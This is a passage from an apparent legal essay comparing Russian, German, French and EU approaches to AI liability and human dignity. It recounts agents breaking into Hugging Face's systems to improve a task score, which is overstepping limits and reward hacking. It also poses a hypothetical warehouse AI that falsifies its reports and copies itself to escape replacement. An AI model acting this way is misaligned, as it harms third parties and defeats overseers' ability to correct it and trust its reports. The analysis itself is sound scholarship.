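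They also want to abandon full compensation, so that large claims don't ruin the industry. Owners would pay only for actual damage, which in Russian law excludes lost profits, and the state would contribute, as it does after nuclear accidents. Excluding lost profits would not protect a company much in a disaster, since destroyed power stations are actual damage. A fixed cap like those in nuclear law would protect it, but would weaken the incentive further. With a cap of 5 billion roubles, the company in the example would expect to pay only 500,000 a year. Taxpayers would bear most of the risk, and victims would be better off than with a bankrupt defendant.

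State compensation cannot help if a harm leaves nobody to claim it. If the 1 in 10,000 chance were of human extinction, the company's expected payout would be zero, whatever its assets and insurance. The payout would also be zero if people survived but AI systems had taken over so completely that no court could enforce a judgment. Strict liability could even favour the more dangerous of two designs. If one causes accidents costing 10 million roubles a year, and the other causes only 2 million in damage but also carries a small risk of extinction or takeover, a company that considers only its liability will choose the second.

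As a partial solution, the American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a limited accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay extra for the risk that nobody could have insured. The July break-in might be such a case, since the known damage was small compared with the danger it revealed. But Russian courts compensate victims for the harm they have suffered and don't award punitive damages, so they would need a new statute to adopt Weil's proposal. They can, however, act before harm occurs. Article 1065 of the Civil Code allows a court to prohibit an activity because it threatens to cause harm in the future.

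## German autonomy risk and French custody of things

A Russian court can apply strict liability to a new activity if people cannot fully control it, but a German court can do so only once parliament has passed a statute. Suppose a driverless car and a cleaning robot run on similar software. If the car injures a pedestrian, its keeper is strictly liable under the German Road Traffic Act. If the robot breaks a customer's leg in a shopping centre, no such statute covers its operator, so the customer has to show that somebody was careless or that the robot was defective. France has a general rule that people are liable for the things in their custody, but French lawyers disagree about who has custody of a thing that learns.

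### One statute for each hazard

German strict liability began with the railways. In the nineteenth century, victims normally had to prove fault, but many accidents caused by steam power were nobody's fault, so passengers and workers bore the losses while the companies kept the profits. An imperial statute of 1871 made railway companies strictly liable, and parliament later passed strict liability laws for cars (1909), aircraft (1922), nuclear power (1959) and genetic engineering (1990).

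Gruber, in *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* ("Strict Liability for Information-Technology Risks"), finds the same bargain in all of these statutes. Society accepts a risk that nobody can fully control, and whoever profits from it guarantees to pay for certain injuries and damage. In return, the statutes cap the sums and exclude purely financial losses. This is close to the Russian Supreme Court's reasoning, but in Germany it is a reason for parliament to legislate and gives the courts no test to apply themselves.

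The courts refuse to extend these statutes to similar hazards. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* ("Non-Contractual Liability for the Autonomy of Others"), compares the autonomy of humans, animals and machines. She defends the principle of one statute per hazard, even though she regards the risks of autonomy as generally uncontrollable. German law already draws fine distinctions for animals. The keeper of a pet dog is strictly liable if it bites someone, but a farmer whose sheepdog bites can avoid liability by proving that he took proper care. With such rules, people know in advance what they must insure. The disadvantage is that the rules can come late. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, 23 years before car keepers became strictly liable.

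For now, German law may leave nobody to sue when a digital system malfunctions. The Frankfurt legal sociologist Gunther Teubner and his Maastricht colleague Anna Beckers start their work from this gap. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* ("Digital Actants, Hybrids, Swarms", 2024), they cite an old Federal Court of Justice ruling on a faulty traffic light to show that German law imposes no liability for a pure machine failure. They also quote the civil lawyer Gerhard Wagner, who concludes that "nobody" is liable for a digital system's malfunctions if the company chose, maintained and monitored it properly.

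The gap is narrower than it sounds, because courts can demand a great deal of care and manufacturers are liable for defective products without fault. But manufacturers have a defence if science could not have revealed the defect when they sold the product. In Mayrhofer's view, this protects them from liability for unknown or merely feared risks of autonomous products. Until recently, much of what alignment writers warn about was merely feared. After the break-ins of 2026, a manufacturer could hardly claim that the risk of agents attacking outside computers was unknown or merely feared.

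### Zech: making the people who know most decide

The civil lawyer Herbert Zech, in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Liability for Artificial Intelligence"), argues that strict liability is most useful when people know little about a technology. Under fault liability, judges decide how much care is enough by weighing the benefits of an activity against its risks. They can only do this well if they understand the risks, and developers nearly always understand them better. Judges may also overestimate what a defendant could have foreseen, because they already know the outcome.

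Fault liability also does nothing to discourage activities that are dangerous even when done carefully. Suppose a cleaning robot earns its operator 2 euros per trip but, despite every reasonable precaution, causes an average of 3 euros' worth of injuries. An operator liable only for carelessness pays none of the 3 euros, so the robot keeps running and each trip costs society more than it brings in. Under strict liability, the operator would lose 1 euro per trip. The operator would then have to stop using the robot or make it safer until the average harm fell below 2 euros, and no judge or official would need to know these figures.

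Some legal economists object that strict liability cannot influence people who are unaware of a risk. Zech replies that ignorance comes in degrees, because developers of a new technology can at least see that it may bring new risks. The July break-in supports his view. OpenAI did not predict an attack on Hugging Face, but one of its teams had seen agents getting onto the internet in May, when no court or regulator knew about it.

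Zech rejects the complaint that strict liability would stifle innovation. He argues that it forbids nothing, and that without it a state might have to ban a technology it understood too poorly to regulate. He would apply strict liability only to clearly defined digital systems and cap the damages so that insurers could calculate the risk. He would also require insurance or other financial security, because otherwise firms could put dangerous activities into companies with hardly any assets. His caps would still leave the largest disasters partly uncovered.

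Strict liability has another weakness, which Zech discusses at length. The victim must still prove who caused the harm. If a driverless car crashes because of false data from another vehicle or a traffic platform, the victim can identify the car but perhaps not the source of the data. If only the car's operator has to pay, the people who supply bad data have little reason to be careful. Zech therefore suggests that, where connected systems are widespread, there should be an AI accident insurance scheme modelled on Germany's insurance for accidents at work. Victims would only have to show that a system of the insured kind caused the harm. Manufacturers and professional operators would pay contributions based on risk, with surcharges for misconduct, and the insurer could sue anyone who had broken their duties.

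### What counts as an autonomous decision

Teubner thinks Zech misdescribes AI systems by treating them as tools, however complicated. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* ("Digital Legal Subjects"), Teubner (2019) proposes three conditions for calling a software agent autonomous in the legal sense. The agent must face a choice between alternatives, and it must choose by optimising across several criteria. Its programmer must also be unable to predict its behaviour or explain it afterwards, and so can only correct it after the event. *Autonomy risk* is the risk that arises because no person fixed such decisions in advance.

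Teubner bases his legal test on how people deal with the software, especially when they let it make decisions for them. He does not require intelligence, feelings or self-awareness. He mentions pursuing one's own goals as one of many criteria that other disciplines use, but leaves it out of his test.

The definition therefore covers misaligned behaviour without anyone having to show that the system is misaligned. Suppose a software agent that buys steel for a factory joins an illegal price-fixing arrangement. Perhaps its training rewarded only low costs, or perhaps it had the goals its makers intended but misunderstood the law. Alignment writers would call the agent misaligned only in the first case. For Teubner, the factory is liable in both, because it delegated the decision and the decision was unlawful. Victims therefore don't have to prove what happened inside the model, which even its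 developers may be unable to determine. But a badly misaligned system that has so far behaved lawfully creates no liability.

Teubner writes that autonomous software brings a massive "loss of control" (Kontrollverlust). He means that operators can no longer determine or predict particular decisions, which is normal for such software, and he assumes that a programmer can still correct it afterwards. Alignment writers use "loss of control" to mean that nobody can correct the system any longer.

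### Three risks and three kinds of liability

Most German scholars who see a gap want to fill it with a new strict-liability statute. Teubner objects that existing strict liability was designed for things that fail physically, such as a boiler that explodes, whereas software may work perfectly and still decide wrongly. If a program writes a news story that damages a politician's reputation, a court has to weigh the politician's rights against the freedom of the press to decide whether anyone acted unlawfully. Strict liability leaves out this weighing. It also normally excludes purely financial losses, which are often the only kind a trading program causes.

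A legislature could easily write a statute that covered financial losses. The point about unlawfulness is more serious, but it matters mainly in areas such as speech and competition. When a cleaning robot breaks somebody's leg, nobody needs to weigh competing rights, and Teubner's approach may be worse for the victim. If the robot had swerved to avoid a child, and any well-designed robot would have done the same, it would have made no wrong decision, so the operator would owe nothing under Teubner's approach but would have to pay under Zech's.

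Beckers and Teubner do not propose a single replacement. They distinguish three situations and design a separate kind of liability for each.

In the simplest case, a software agent acts for a principal, the person or company that uses it. This is autonomy risk in its pure form, and the principal pays for the agent's unlawful decisions even if he made no mistake himself. One example is automated investment advice. If a human adviser at a bank gives a client negligent advice, the bank is liable under section 278 of the Civil Code, which makes debtors responsible for the people they use to carry out a contract. If software gives the same advice, the bank is liable under the prevailing view only if it was careless itself. Teubner considers this unequal treatment, since the bank could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

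His argument works well for contracts but less well for accidents between strangers. German law lets an employer avoid liability for such accidents by proving that it carefully selected and supervised the employee who caused them. Under equal treatment, someone who used software would have the same defence. Beckers and Teubner want stricter liability, and their better argument for it is that the principal chose to delegate the decision and benefits from doing so.

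People and software may also work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Beckers and Teubner call such an association a *hybrid*, and one of their examples is journalism in which reporters and algorithms produce stories together. The risk is that a hybrid causes harm that nobody can trace to any one member. They treat the hybrid as a network whose members share the liability. The victim makes the whole claim in one place, and the members then divide the cost according to their shares in the network. In the longer term, they suggest, the legislature could make the hybrid itself a legal person.

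Teubner admits that this is much less certain and that nobody has tried it yet. It is also hard to say how close the cooperation must be to count as a hybrid. Many office workers now draft documents with AI, and if they all form hybrids with their software, an exceptional form of liability would become the usual one.

Finally, many systems may interact in such a way that no one can identify the actor or the chain of causes. Beckers and Teubner call this a *swarm*. They apply the idea to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while trading programs reacted to one another. A swarm has no agent whose principal could pay and no stable group that could count as a hybrid. The state would therefore define a pool of connected activities and oblige everyone in it to contribute to a compensation fund, partly before any damage occurred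 and partly afterwards.

The fund closely resembles Zech's accident insurance, although Zech regards AI systems as tools and Beckers and Teubner regard them as actors. Both proposals make the industry pay collectively when nobody can prove causation. Both would also make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones, a problem Zech tries to limit through surcharges and lawsuits against those at fault.

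### Partial legal capacity

Beckers and Teubner reject the idea of an "electronic person" that would own assets and pay for the damage it caused. Teubner wants to give software agents only *partial legal capacity*, the ability to do certain things that have legal effects. An agent could conclude a contract in its principal's name, or breach one of the principal's duties, but it would have no assets or liabilities of its own. He compares the agent to an employee who signs for a company and whose mistakes the company has to answer for.

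The courts see no need for this. In a 2012 case about an automated flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration sent by a computer comes from the person who uses it. Teubner calls this a fiction once the software itself decides whether to make a contract and on what terms.

One objection is that software has no will and cannot intend to make a binding declaration. Teubner answers that German courts no longer require this intention even from humans. They ask whether others could reasonably understand a person's conduct as binding and whether the person should have realised this. He believes programmers could build knowledge of such social norms into software.

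Many German scholars also argue that legal status for software would violate human dignity. Teubner replies that if delegating decisions to algorithms were unconstitutional, the state would have to ban it. He argues that the state could not consistently allow people to delegate and then pretend that they had not. This answers those who object to delegation itself, but someone could accept delegation and still object to calling the software a legal subject.

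The most practical objection to partial capacity is that it may be unnecessary. A statute could state that anyone who uses an autonomous system is liable for its unlawful decisions as if they were his own. The result would be the same, and nobody would need to decide what kind of subject the software was. Teubner could reply that a court must still judge the software's decision by some standard, such as the "reasonable algorithm" that he and Beckers propose, modelled on the reasonable person courts use to measure carelessness. But a court can apply a standard to a product without treating it as a legal subject, as it does when it finds that a car's brakes were defective.

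### Who has custody of a thing that learns?

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their custody (*garde*). The phrase was in the code of 1804, but courts made little use of it until a landmark judgment in 1896 about a boiler explosion that killed a man on a tugboat. In 1930, after an overturned lorry injured a girl, the Court of Cassation held that custodians cannot escape liability by proving that they were not at fault. They must prove an external cause, such as force majeure. Road accidents have had their own statute since 1985, but the general rule still applies to most other things.

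The court defined custody in 1941 as the use, direction and control of a thing, in a case where a thief had taken a doctor's car and run over a postman. It decided that the doctor was no longer the custodian because he had lost all three powers to the thief. Custody requires no understanding. In 1984 the court held a three-year-old boy liable as custodian of a stick that had injured another child's eye. French victims can therefore rely on Article 1242 without addressing the questions about mind and will that dominate the debate on criminal guilt.

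Victims do have to show that the thing played an active part in causing the harm. Courts presume this when a moving thing hits someone, but otherwise the victim must usually show that the thing was abnormal in some way. The lawyer Philippe Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?* ("Towards 'Presumed' Civil Liability?"), points out how difficult that can be with a complex algorithm.

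It is also hard to tell who has custody of a thing when the person holding it cannot see inside it. In his 1946 thesis, the French lawyer Berthold Goldman therefore separated *custody of structure*, which stays with whoever can check a thing's internal condition, from *custody of behaviour*, which belongs to whoever handles it. The Court of Cassation adopted the distinction in 1956, in a case about oxygen cylinders that had exploded during a delivery. The carrier decided how to handle the cylinders but could not inspect their contents. Under this distinction, a carrier who drops a cylinder on someone's foot is liable as custodian of its behaviour, while the custodian of its structure is liable if it explodes because of a hidden flaw.

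Métais reports a proposal to apply this distinction to AI by giving the hardware manufacturer custody of the physical structure and the software developer custody of the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. He objects that the proposal does not work for systems without a physical body, which now include the most capable ones.

The proposal also changes the meaning of the distinction between structure and behaviour. A cylinder's "behaviour" was how somebody handled it, but a trained model's conduct comes largely from the numbers inside it, which are more like the cylinder's contents. By the original logic, a developer who can inspect and retrain a model has custody of its structure, and so is liable for what the model has learned. The user would be liable for the task he gave it and where he let it run. This version works for systems without a body. It is less clear once the user trains the model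 further, because, as Zech notes, whoever trains a system gains influence over its risks.

Someone may have custody of a self-learning system even though nobody fully controls it, because French courts have never required a custodian to be able to predict what a thing will do. The code's rule on animals, Article 1243, is even clearer, because it makes owners liable even for animals that have strayed or escaped. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to software that acts independently.

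Two French doctoral theses disagree about whether existing liability law can be made to work for AI. Simonyan (2021), in *Le droit face à l'intelligence artificielle* ("The Law Confronted with Artificial Intelligence"), considers fault liability unsuited to AI but thinks courts could adapt the liability for things. He opposes both legal personality for AI and a new legal category between persons and things. Vial (2022), in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile* ("Artificial Intelligence Systems and Civil Liability"), concludes that neither the general rules nor those on defective products apply properly to AI, and has drafted a bill to replace them. The bill sorts systems into four grades, the highest of which covers fully autonomous systems. Systems in the lowest grade would need only a declaration in advance, and those in the other three would need official approval.

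Vial's bill would bring France closer to the German approach of special rules for special hazards. One advantage is that someone would have to examine a highly autonomous system before anyone used it, which liability alone cannot ensure. But grading systems by autonomy would not necessarily catch misaligned goals, since an applicant could accurately describe how independently a system works without knowing what goals it has learned. The government's 2017 draft reform of civil liability was more conservative. It would have written the courts' definition of custody into the code but limited the rule to tangible things, which would probably have excluded software.

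### The European directives

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose information about a system, and presume a company was at fault if it refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal and formally withdrew it in October. The EU still has no general liability regime for AI, as Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* ("Liability for Defective Artificial Intelligence Systems").

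In 2024 the EU adopted a new directive on defective products that expressly covers software and AI systems. Victims don't have to prove fault, but the product must be defective, and courts may presume a defect if the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The directive therefore suits autonomous systems better than the old law did, though a bad decision by such a system is not automatically a defect.

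It also covers only some kinds of loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures people, but not if it loses their money. The article gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

The deadline for putting the directive into national law is 9 December 2026. The Bundestag passed the German law in the week of 5 October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) ("Comprehensive Modernisation of Product Liability Law"). The law takes effect on the deadline and lets consumers claim for lost data, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("New Product Liability Law"). France appears to be late. In October ActuIA still described the directive as awaiting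 transposition, and the parliamentarian Sacha Houlié has asked the justice minister how the government intends to proceed, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853* ("Deadlines for Transposing European Directive 2024/2853"). Until France acts, victims there cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing French law in line with it as far as they can.

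### Applying the rules to the July break-in

The new directive would not have helped Hugging Face. According to the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024) ("Liability for Defective Products"), the directive compensates only natural persons and applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. In addition, OpenAI was testing the agents internally, not selling them.

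If German law applied, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The earlier warnings and missing safeguards would give it a good case. But the main rule on accidents protects only certain interests, such as property, and it is doubtful whether reading or copying data damages property. So Hugging Face might recover little even if it proved that OpenAI was careless.

A single company, OpenAI, ran all the agents in the break-in, so Hugging Face would not need to divide the damage among them. The break-in does resemble a swarm, since hundreds of agents took part and nobody could sensibly say how much of the damage each one caused. But the number of agents does not justify a compensation fund, which would make OpenAI's competitors pay for its test.

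The rule for agents acting for a principal fits better. OpenAI delegated the choice of methods to the agents, so it would be liable for their unlawful decisions no matter which agent did what. Its best defence would be that the agents had left their assigned task. German law distinguishes between an employee who causes harm while doing the job and one who uses the job as an opportunity to cause it, like a painter who steals from a customer's house. Most of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task, but they apparently carried it out to get a better score on that task. A court could reasonably find this connection close enough. Otherwise, liability would disappear in some of the worst cases of misaligned goals, where a system departs furthest from what its users wanted.

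French law would reach a similar result in fewer steps. OpenAI controlled both the internal structure of the models and their use. For days nobody there was directing the agents in practice, but unlike the doctor whose car was stolen, OpenAI had not lost its powers to another person who could become the custodian. Hugging Face would still have to persuade the court that software is a "thing". Purely financial loss would be less of an obstacle than in Germany, because French law has no closed list of protected interests.

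The outcome would be harder to predict if the agents belonged to ten companies and had met on a public message board. Beckers and Teubner's fund would then make sense, because it might be impossible to establish whose agent had done what. French courts developed another solution for cases in which several hunters fire at the same moment and a bystander is hit. If nobody can tell whose shot caused the injury, a court may treat all the hunters as joint custodians, and the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. Applying this rule to AI agents would give each company a strong reason to find out whom its agents were working with.

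## Human dignity in German and French law

Constitutional lawyers in Germany and France can object to a machine's decision even if it leaves everyone better off, because human dignity concerns how the state treats people as well as what happens to them. By contrast, people can claim compensation only after they have suffered harm.

Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The state may limit most other rights for important public interests, as when it imprisons a burglar, but it may not limit dignity. A court that finds a violation of dignity does not weigh it against the benefits, and even a constitutional amendment may not alter the principle. The law professor Olivier Jouanjan notes that an earlier draft opened with the statement that the state exists for human beings and not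 the other way round.

Since courts may not balance dignity against anything else, almost everything depends on what counts as a violation. German courts use the *object formula*, under which the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig developed it in the 1950s from Kant's principle that people must never treat one another merely as means. Taken literally, the formula would cover far too much, because people have to obey the law whatever their interests and so are often mere objects of it. The Federal Constitutional Court conceded this in 1970 and said that the formula only indicates a direction. For a violation, the treatment has to call into question, as a matter of principle, whether the person counts as a subject. In 1969, for example, the court said that the state may not register and catalogue someone's whole personality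 as if the person were a thing, but it let officials ask households about their holiday trips.

### The hijacked aircraft

In 2005 the German parliament allowed the air force, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that somebody was about to use to kill people. An example would be a hijacked plane with 100 passengers heading towards a stadium holding 50,000. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held that the hijackers have already made the passengers into objects, and that a state that shot them down would do the same, because it would kill them as a means of saving others, however many others there were.

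The court rejected several arguments against this conclusion. It said the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding was a preposterous fiction. It also rejected the argument that they would die within minutes anyway, because a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. It added that nobody on the ground could be sure they would die, since a fighter pilot sees little of what is happening in the cabin and the situation can change within seconds. It also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon, because that would treat them as part of a thing.

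The state may shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, because doing so holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do and so respects them as subjects. Shooting down an unmanned aircraft raises no question of dignity. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass it. The court also left open whether people might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state and its legal order. The judgment therefore doesn't settle what a government could do in the most extreme disasters that alignment writers discuss.

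### Rules for driverless cars

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, applied this reasoning to software. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led its working group on unavoidable harm. Under the commission's rules, a car must damage property or hit an animal if that prevents injury to a person. It must never choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or "offset" victims against one another. Those who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't, so a car may not save its passengers by swerving into someone on the pavement.

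The commission distinguished programming a car from shooting down a plane because the state would know whom it was killing, whereas a programmer works long before any accident and cannot know who will be in it. Suppose the software steers towards the smaller group when a crash is unavoidable, and this lowers everyone's yearly risk of dying on the road from 4 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Everyone has a reason to want this beforehand, although somebody will eventually be in the smaller group. The commission therefore thought that programming to reduce casualties could be compatible with Article 1 if it lowered every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

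But the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and it called every killing by an autonomous vehicle a wrong. It couldn't agree on what the car should do when several people are already in immediate danger. Programmers would struggle to know what to write if they may reduce casualties in general but may never trade one life for two. The condition of equal risk will also rarely be met, because a rule that spares the larger group favours bus passengers over lone cyclists. Parliament adopted the less controversial part in 2021, when it required driverless cars to give human life the highest priority and forbade them to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

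### Human authorship

*Human authorship* is the central idea of the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023). The council, an independent advisory body, uses the term for people's experience of themselves and others as the originators of what happens. It asks whether each use of AI expands or diminishes that authorship. For example, a statistical prediction can help a social worker judge whether a child is at risk by correcting a mistaken hunch. But adopting the prediction without checking it diminishes her authorship, because she no longer makes the judgment herself.

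People often trust a computer's results more readily than another person's, a tendency the council calls automation bias. As a result, a system that officially only supports decisions can gradually end up making them. Officials would usually have to justify departing from a recommendation. One of the council's proposals is to examine whether they should instead have to justify following it, which would make it harder to accept one without thinking.

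The council says that when software allocates benefits, people become the objects of its "decisions". The council puts the word in quotation marks because it believes software has no intentions and therefore cannot act, decide or bear responsibility. On this view, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not act. This usage sensibly keeps responsibility with people, but an engineer who wants to prevent another break-in still has to describe what the agents were trying to achieve.

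The council does not oppose delegation as such. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who spoke for the council and had also served on the driving commission, argues that even complete delegation can serve human autonomy. According to Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his conditions are that nobody suffers discrimination and that the human side of the individual case isn't lost.

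### France: dignity and the upper hand

No article of the French constitution guarantees dignity in the way Article 1 of the German Basic Law does. The Constitutional Council derived the principle from the preamble of 1946, which recalls the victory over regimes that had tried to enslave and degrade humanity. In *94-343/344 DC* (1994), a decision on two laws about the human body and assisted reproduction, the council held that protecting dignity against all enslavement or degradation is a principle of constitutional status. It then approved both laws, including a rule that allowed clinics to stop conserving some embryos after five years. It said that it was not its place to question parliament's choices in the light of changing knowledge and techniques, and that the laws reconciled constitutional rules. The French principle therefore leaves parliament more room than the German one.

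France's data protection law of 1978 declares that computing must not harm human identity, and it forbids machines to take certain serious decisions about people on their own. Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017), in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How Can Humans Keep the Upper Hand?"), examine what has become of that ban. They wrote for the French data protection authority, the CNIL, after 45 public events with about 3,000 participants. They treat freedom and responsibility as parts of human dignity, which delegation to machines can erode. If a program diagnoses cancer better than doctors do, a doctor takes a risk by disagreeing with it, so the program in effect makes the decision, even though the doctor is still the decision-maker in law.

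The ban has weakened over time. In 1981 the CNIL blocked a health ministry system for identifying children at risk, even though the ministry had promised that people would check the results. Demiaux and Si Abdallah doubt that it would block such a system today. Since 2004 banks have been able to refuse loans automatically, provided that the customer can ask a person to review the case. Demiaux and Si Abdallah suggest that people could review whole series of decisions, together with the system's settings and effects, because checking every decision would defeat the purpose of automation. Such a review could reveal that a system rejects too many single mothers, but it would do less to help an individual mother whose unusual circumstances the system had not taken into account.

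They also come close to describing the problem of misaligned goals as alignment researchers understand it. They propose a duty of *loyalty*, which would require those who design and run an algorithm to respect the interests of its users and of society. But they point out that a machine learning algorithm may behave in ways its designers don't understand, so the designers' loyalty is no longer enough. One would have to speak of the algorithm itself as loyal, if that means anything, or else ensure that it does nothing undesirable without being able to say in advance what would be undesirable.

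In 2018 the French Constitutional Council partly addressed the problem by ruling that a public authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the person responsible for it.

### The argument against automated decisions

The German and French texts support the argument that an authority treats a person as a mere object when it leaves a serious decision about him entirely to software, even if the decision is correct. None of them sets out the argument in quite this form. For example, a welfare office might let software decide that a disabled man can't keep his paid carer, without any official looking at the case. The man has a claim to count as a subject, someone who leads his own life and can give reasons for what he needs. The office respects that claim only if someone who can understand his reasons considers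 them and answers for the result, which software cannot do.

The claim about software is less certain than the claim that the man is a subject, which few people would deny. The German Ethics Council held that existing systems lacked the understanding that judgement requires, and doubted that machines would ever have it. Language models can now discuss an individual case in detail, and philosophers disagree about whether they understand it. But a model still cannot be held accountable for a decision as an official can, by facing a court or losing a job.

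The weakest step in the argument is the claim about what respect requires. Hardly anyone feels degraded when a computer calculates their income tax, and since 2017 German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions if a legal rule permits them and they involve no discretion or assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union strengthened people's claim to reasons for automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data, that it had to be clear enough for her to challenge the result, and that a formula alone was not sufficient.

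Critics say that dignity is too vague to decide such cases, and the Federal Constitutional Court itself insists that the answer depends on the specific situation. Vagueness is more harmful here than in the concept of social danger, because a finding that something violates dignity settles the case, whereas Russian and Chinese judges can no longer use social danger to create crimes. Legislators can help by naming particular practices. The EU's AI Act, for example, has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025, partly on the grounds that they may violate dignity.

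The state can also invoke dignity to overrule the person it should protect. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-tossing" in a nightclub, although Manuel Wackenheim, whom the customers threw, wanted to keep his job. Similarly, an applicant who fears prejudiced officials might prefer a decision by machine, and it is hard to see why the state should protect her from it. The driving commission objected to paternalism by machines. It argued that a car should not be able to stop a tired driver from setting off, and that a care robot should not force a patient to take medicine. Both worries, about paternalism by the state and by machines, support a right to a human decision that people can waive.

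Human officials treat people as cases too. A clerk who has ten minutes per file and applies a points table gives the disabled man no more of a hearing than software would. The Ethics Council acknowledges that algorithms can even reveal unnoticed human prejudice. Defenders of the argument can reply that the clerk could stop and listen, but this matters little if the clerk never does, and automation bias makes it less likely once a machine has made a recommendation. A law that merely requires a human signature on every decision would not protect dignity in practice.

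### Would legal status for machines cheapen human dignity?

Some German scholars fear that granting software partial legal capacity, as Teubner proposes, would threaten human dignity, because dignity depends on a firm line between persons and things. Teubner replied that they should then demand a ban on delegating decisions to software. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software Agents with Legal Capacity"), rejects partial legal capacity but sees nothing to ban either. She argues that only humans have dignity and that, in the legal sense, only humans make autonomous decisions. She would rather give legal status to forests, ponds and mudflats than to artificial systems.

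Auer's definition doesn't help the disabled man much, because under it an official who has never heard of him has legally decided his case. But she is right that legal status and dignity are separate. Companies have had legal personality for centuries without lowering anyone's dignity.

Gaede's argument about self-aware AI makes it conceivable that machines could have dignity in the sense of Article 1. The state can destroy an unmanned aircraft without raising a constitutional problem, but switching off a machine with dignity would be harder to justify. Even then, the court's reasoning about hijackers would presumably let the state stop a machine that was attacking people.

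### A system that does everything right

A hypothetical country hands all its public decisions, from school places to the early release of prisoners, to one AI system. The system reliably does what the government and the voters want. Officials can correct or stop it at any time, and nobody can find a decision that a person would have made better. An alignment writer may well call the system a success, because it has no misaligned goals and nobody has lost control of it.

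On the dignity view, a prisoner is wronged when an AI system refuses his release, because no human being has considered his reasons and nobody will answer to him for the refusal. The officials have handed over the decision, and he has become the object of a procedure. German law would not allow this in any case, because the Basic Law entrusts judging to judges and administrative law reserves discretionary decisions for people.

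This wrong has to be weighed against the mistakes human officials make. Suppose officials would mistakenly turn down 60 of every 1,000 applicants for a benefit, and the system would mistakenly turn down none. If the country keeps the officials, 60 people lose money they need so that all 1,000 can have a human hearing, and those 60 are subjects too. The ban on offsetting lives doesn't settle the matter, because nobody is killing one applicant to help another. The driving commission's reasoning even supports using the system, since everyone has a reason to prefer fewer mistakes before they know whom the mistakes will affect. Giving a human hearing to those who ask for one seems better than banning the system, although a person who overrules it will sometimes be wrong.

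In the opposite hypothetical, a port company trains an AI system to manage its warehouses and rewards it for freeing up space. The system learns to mark good cargo as spoiled so that workers destroy it. It falsifies its reports, and when engineers plan to replace it, it copies itself to another server. The only harm is to property.

An alignment writer would find this alarming, because a more powerful system with the same tendencies could do far worse. A dignity lawyer would find little to object to, because the system has degraded nobody and the driving commission's rules even require machines to sacrifice property before people. The company's customers would have to rely on contract and liability law. The break-in of July 2026 is similar. Dignity would be relevant mainly if the agents had obtained people's personal data, since German courts base data protection partly on Article 1.

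### Losing influence without a rebellion

Some alignment writers would not call the obedient system a success either. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity loses its influence without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will depend on people less and may have less reason to look after them. Votes and consumer choices might then matter less too. The loss of influence could become irreversible even if each system did what its owner wanted.

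German and French writers had already described parts of this process. The driving commission warned against people becoming irreversibly subjugated to technical systems, because drivers and surgeons who stop practising lose the skills they would need to take over again. Grunwald feared that automation bias could cause a "creeping loss of human autonomy and freedom" (quoted in Euro Security's *KIT expert on current topic*). Demiaux and Si Abdallah found a similar gradual change in the law, as society came to tolerate automated decisions that the CNIL would have blocked in 1981.

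Kulveit and his colleagues fear that the process might lead to a world that no longer serves human interests or in which humans don't survive. A dignity lawyer can object much earlier, when an official stops exercising judgment and an applicant gets no hearing, without showing that anything worse will follow. This is an advantage while forecasts of catastrophe remain disputed.

But dignity is poorly suited to stopping a trend. A German constitutional complaint must come from someone whose own rights the state has infringed through a particular act or omission, and there may never be such a person if the economy only gradually comes to need fewer people. The Ethics Council would also approve of many of the individual steps in that trend, because they give doctors more time for their patients or correct an official's prejudice. The collective reviews that Demiaux and Si Abdallah propose would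 suit the problem better if the reviewers also asked how many decisions people could still make without the system.

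## The French critique of rule by numbers

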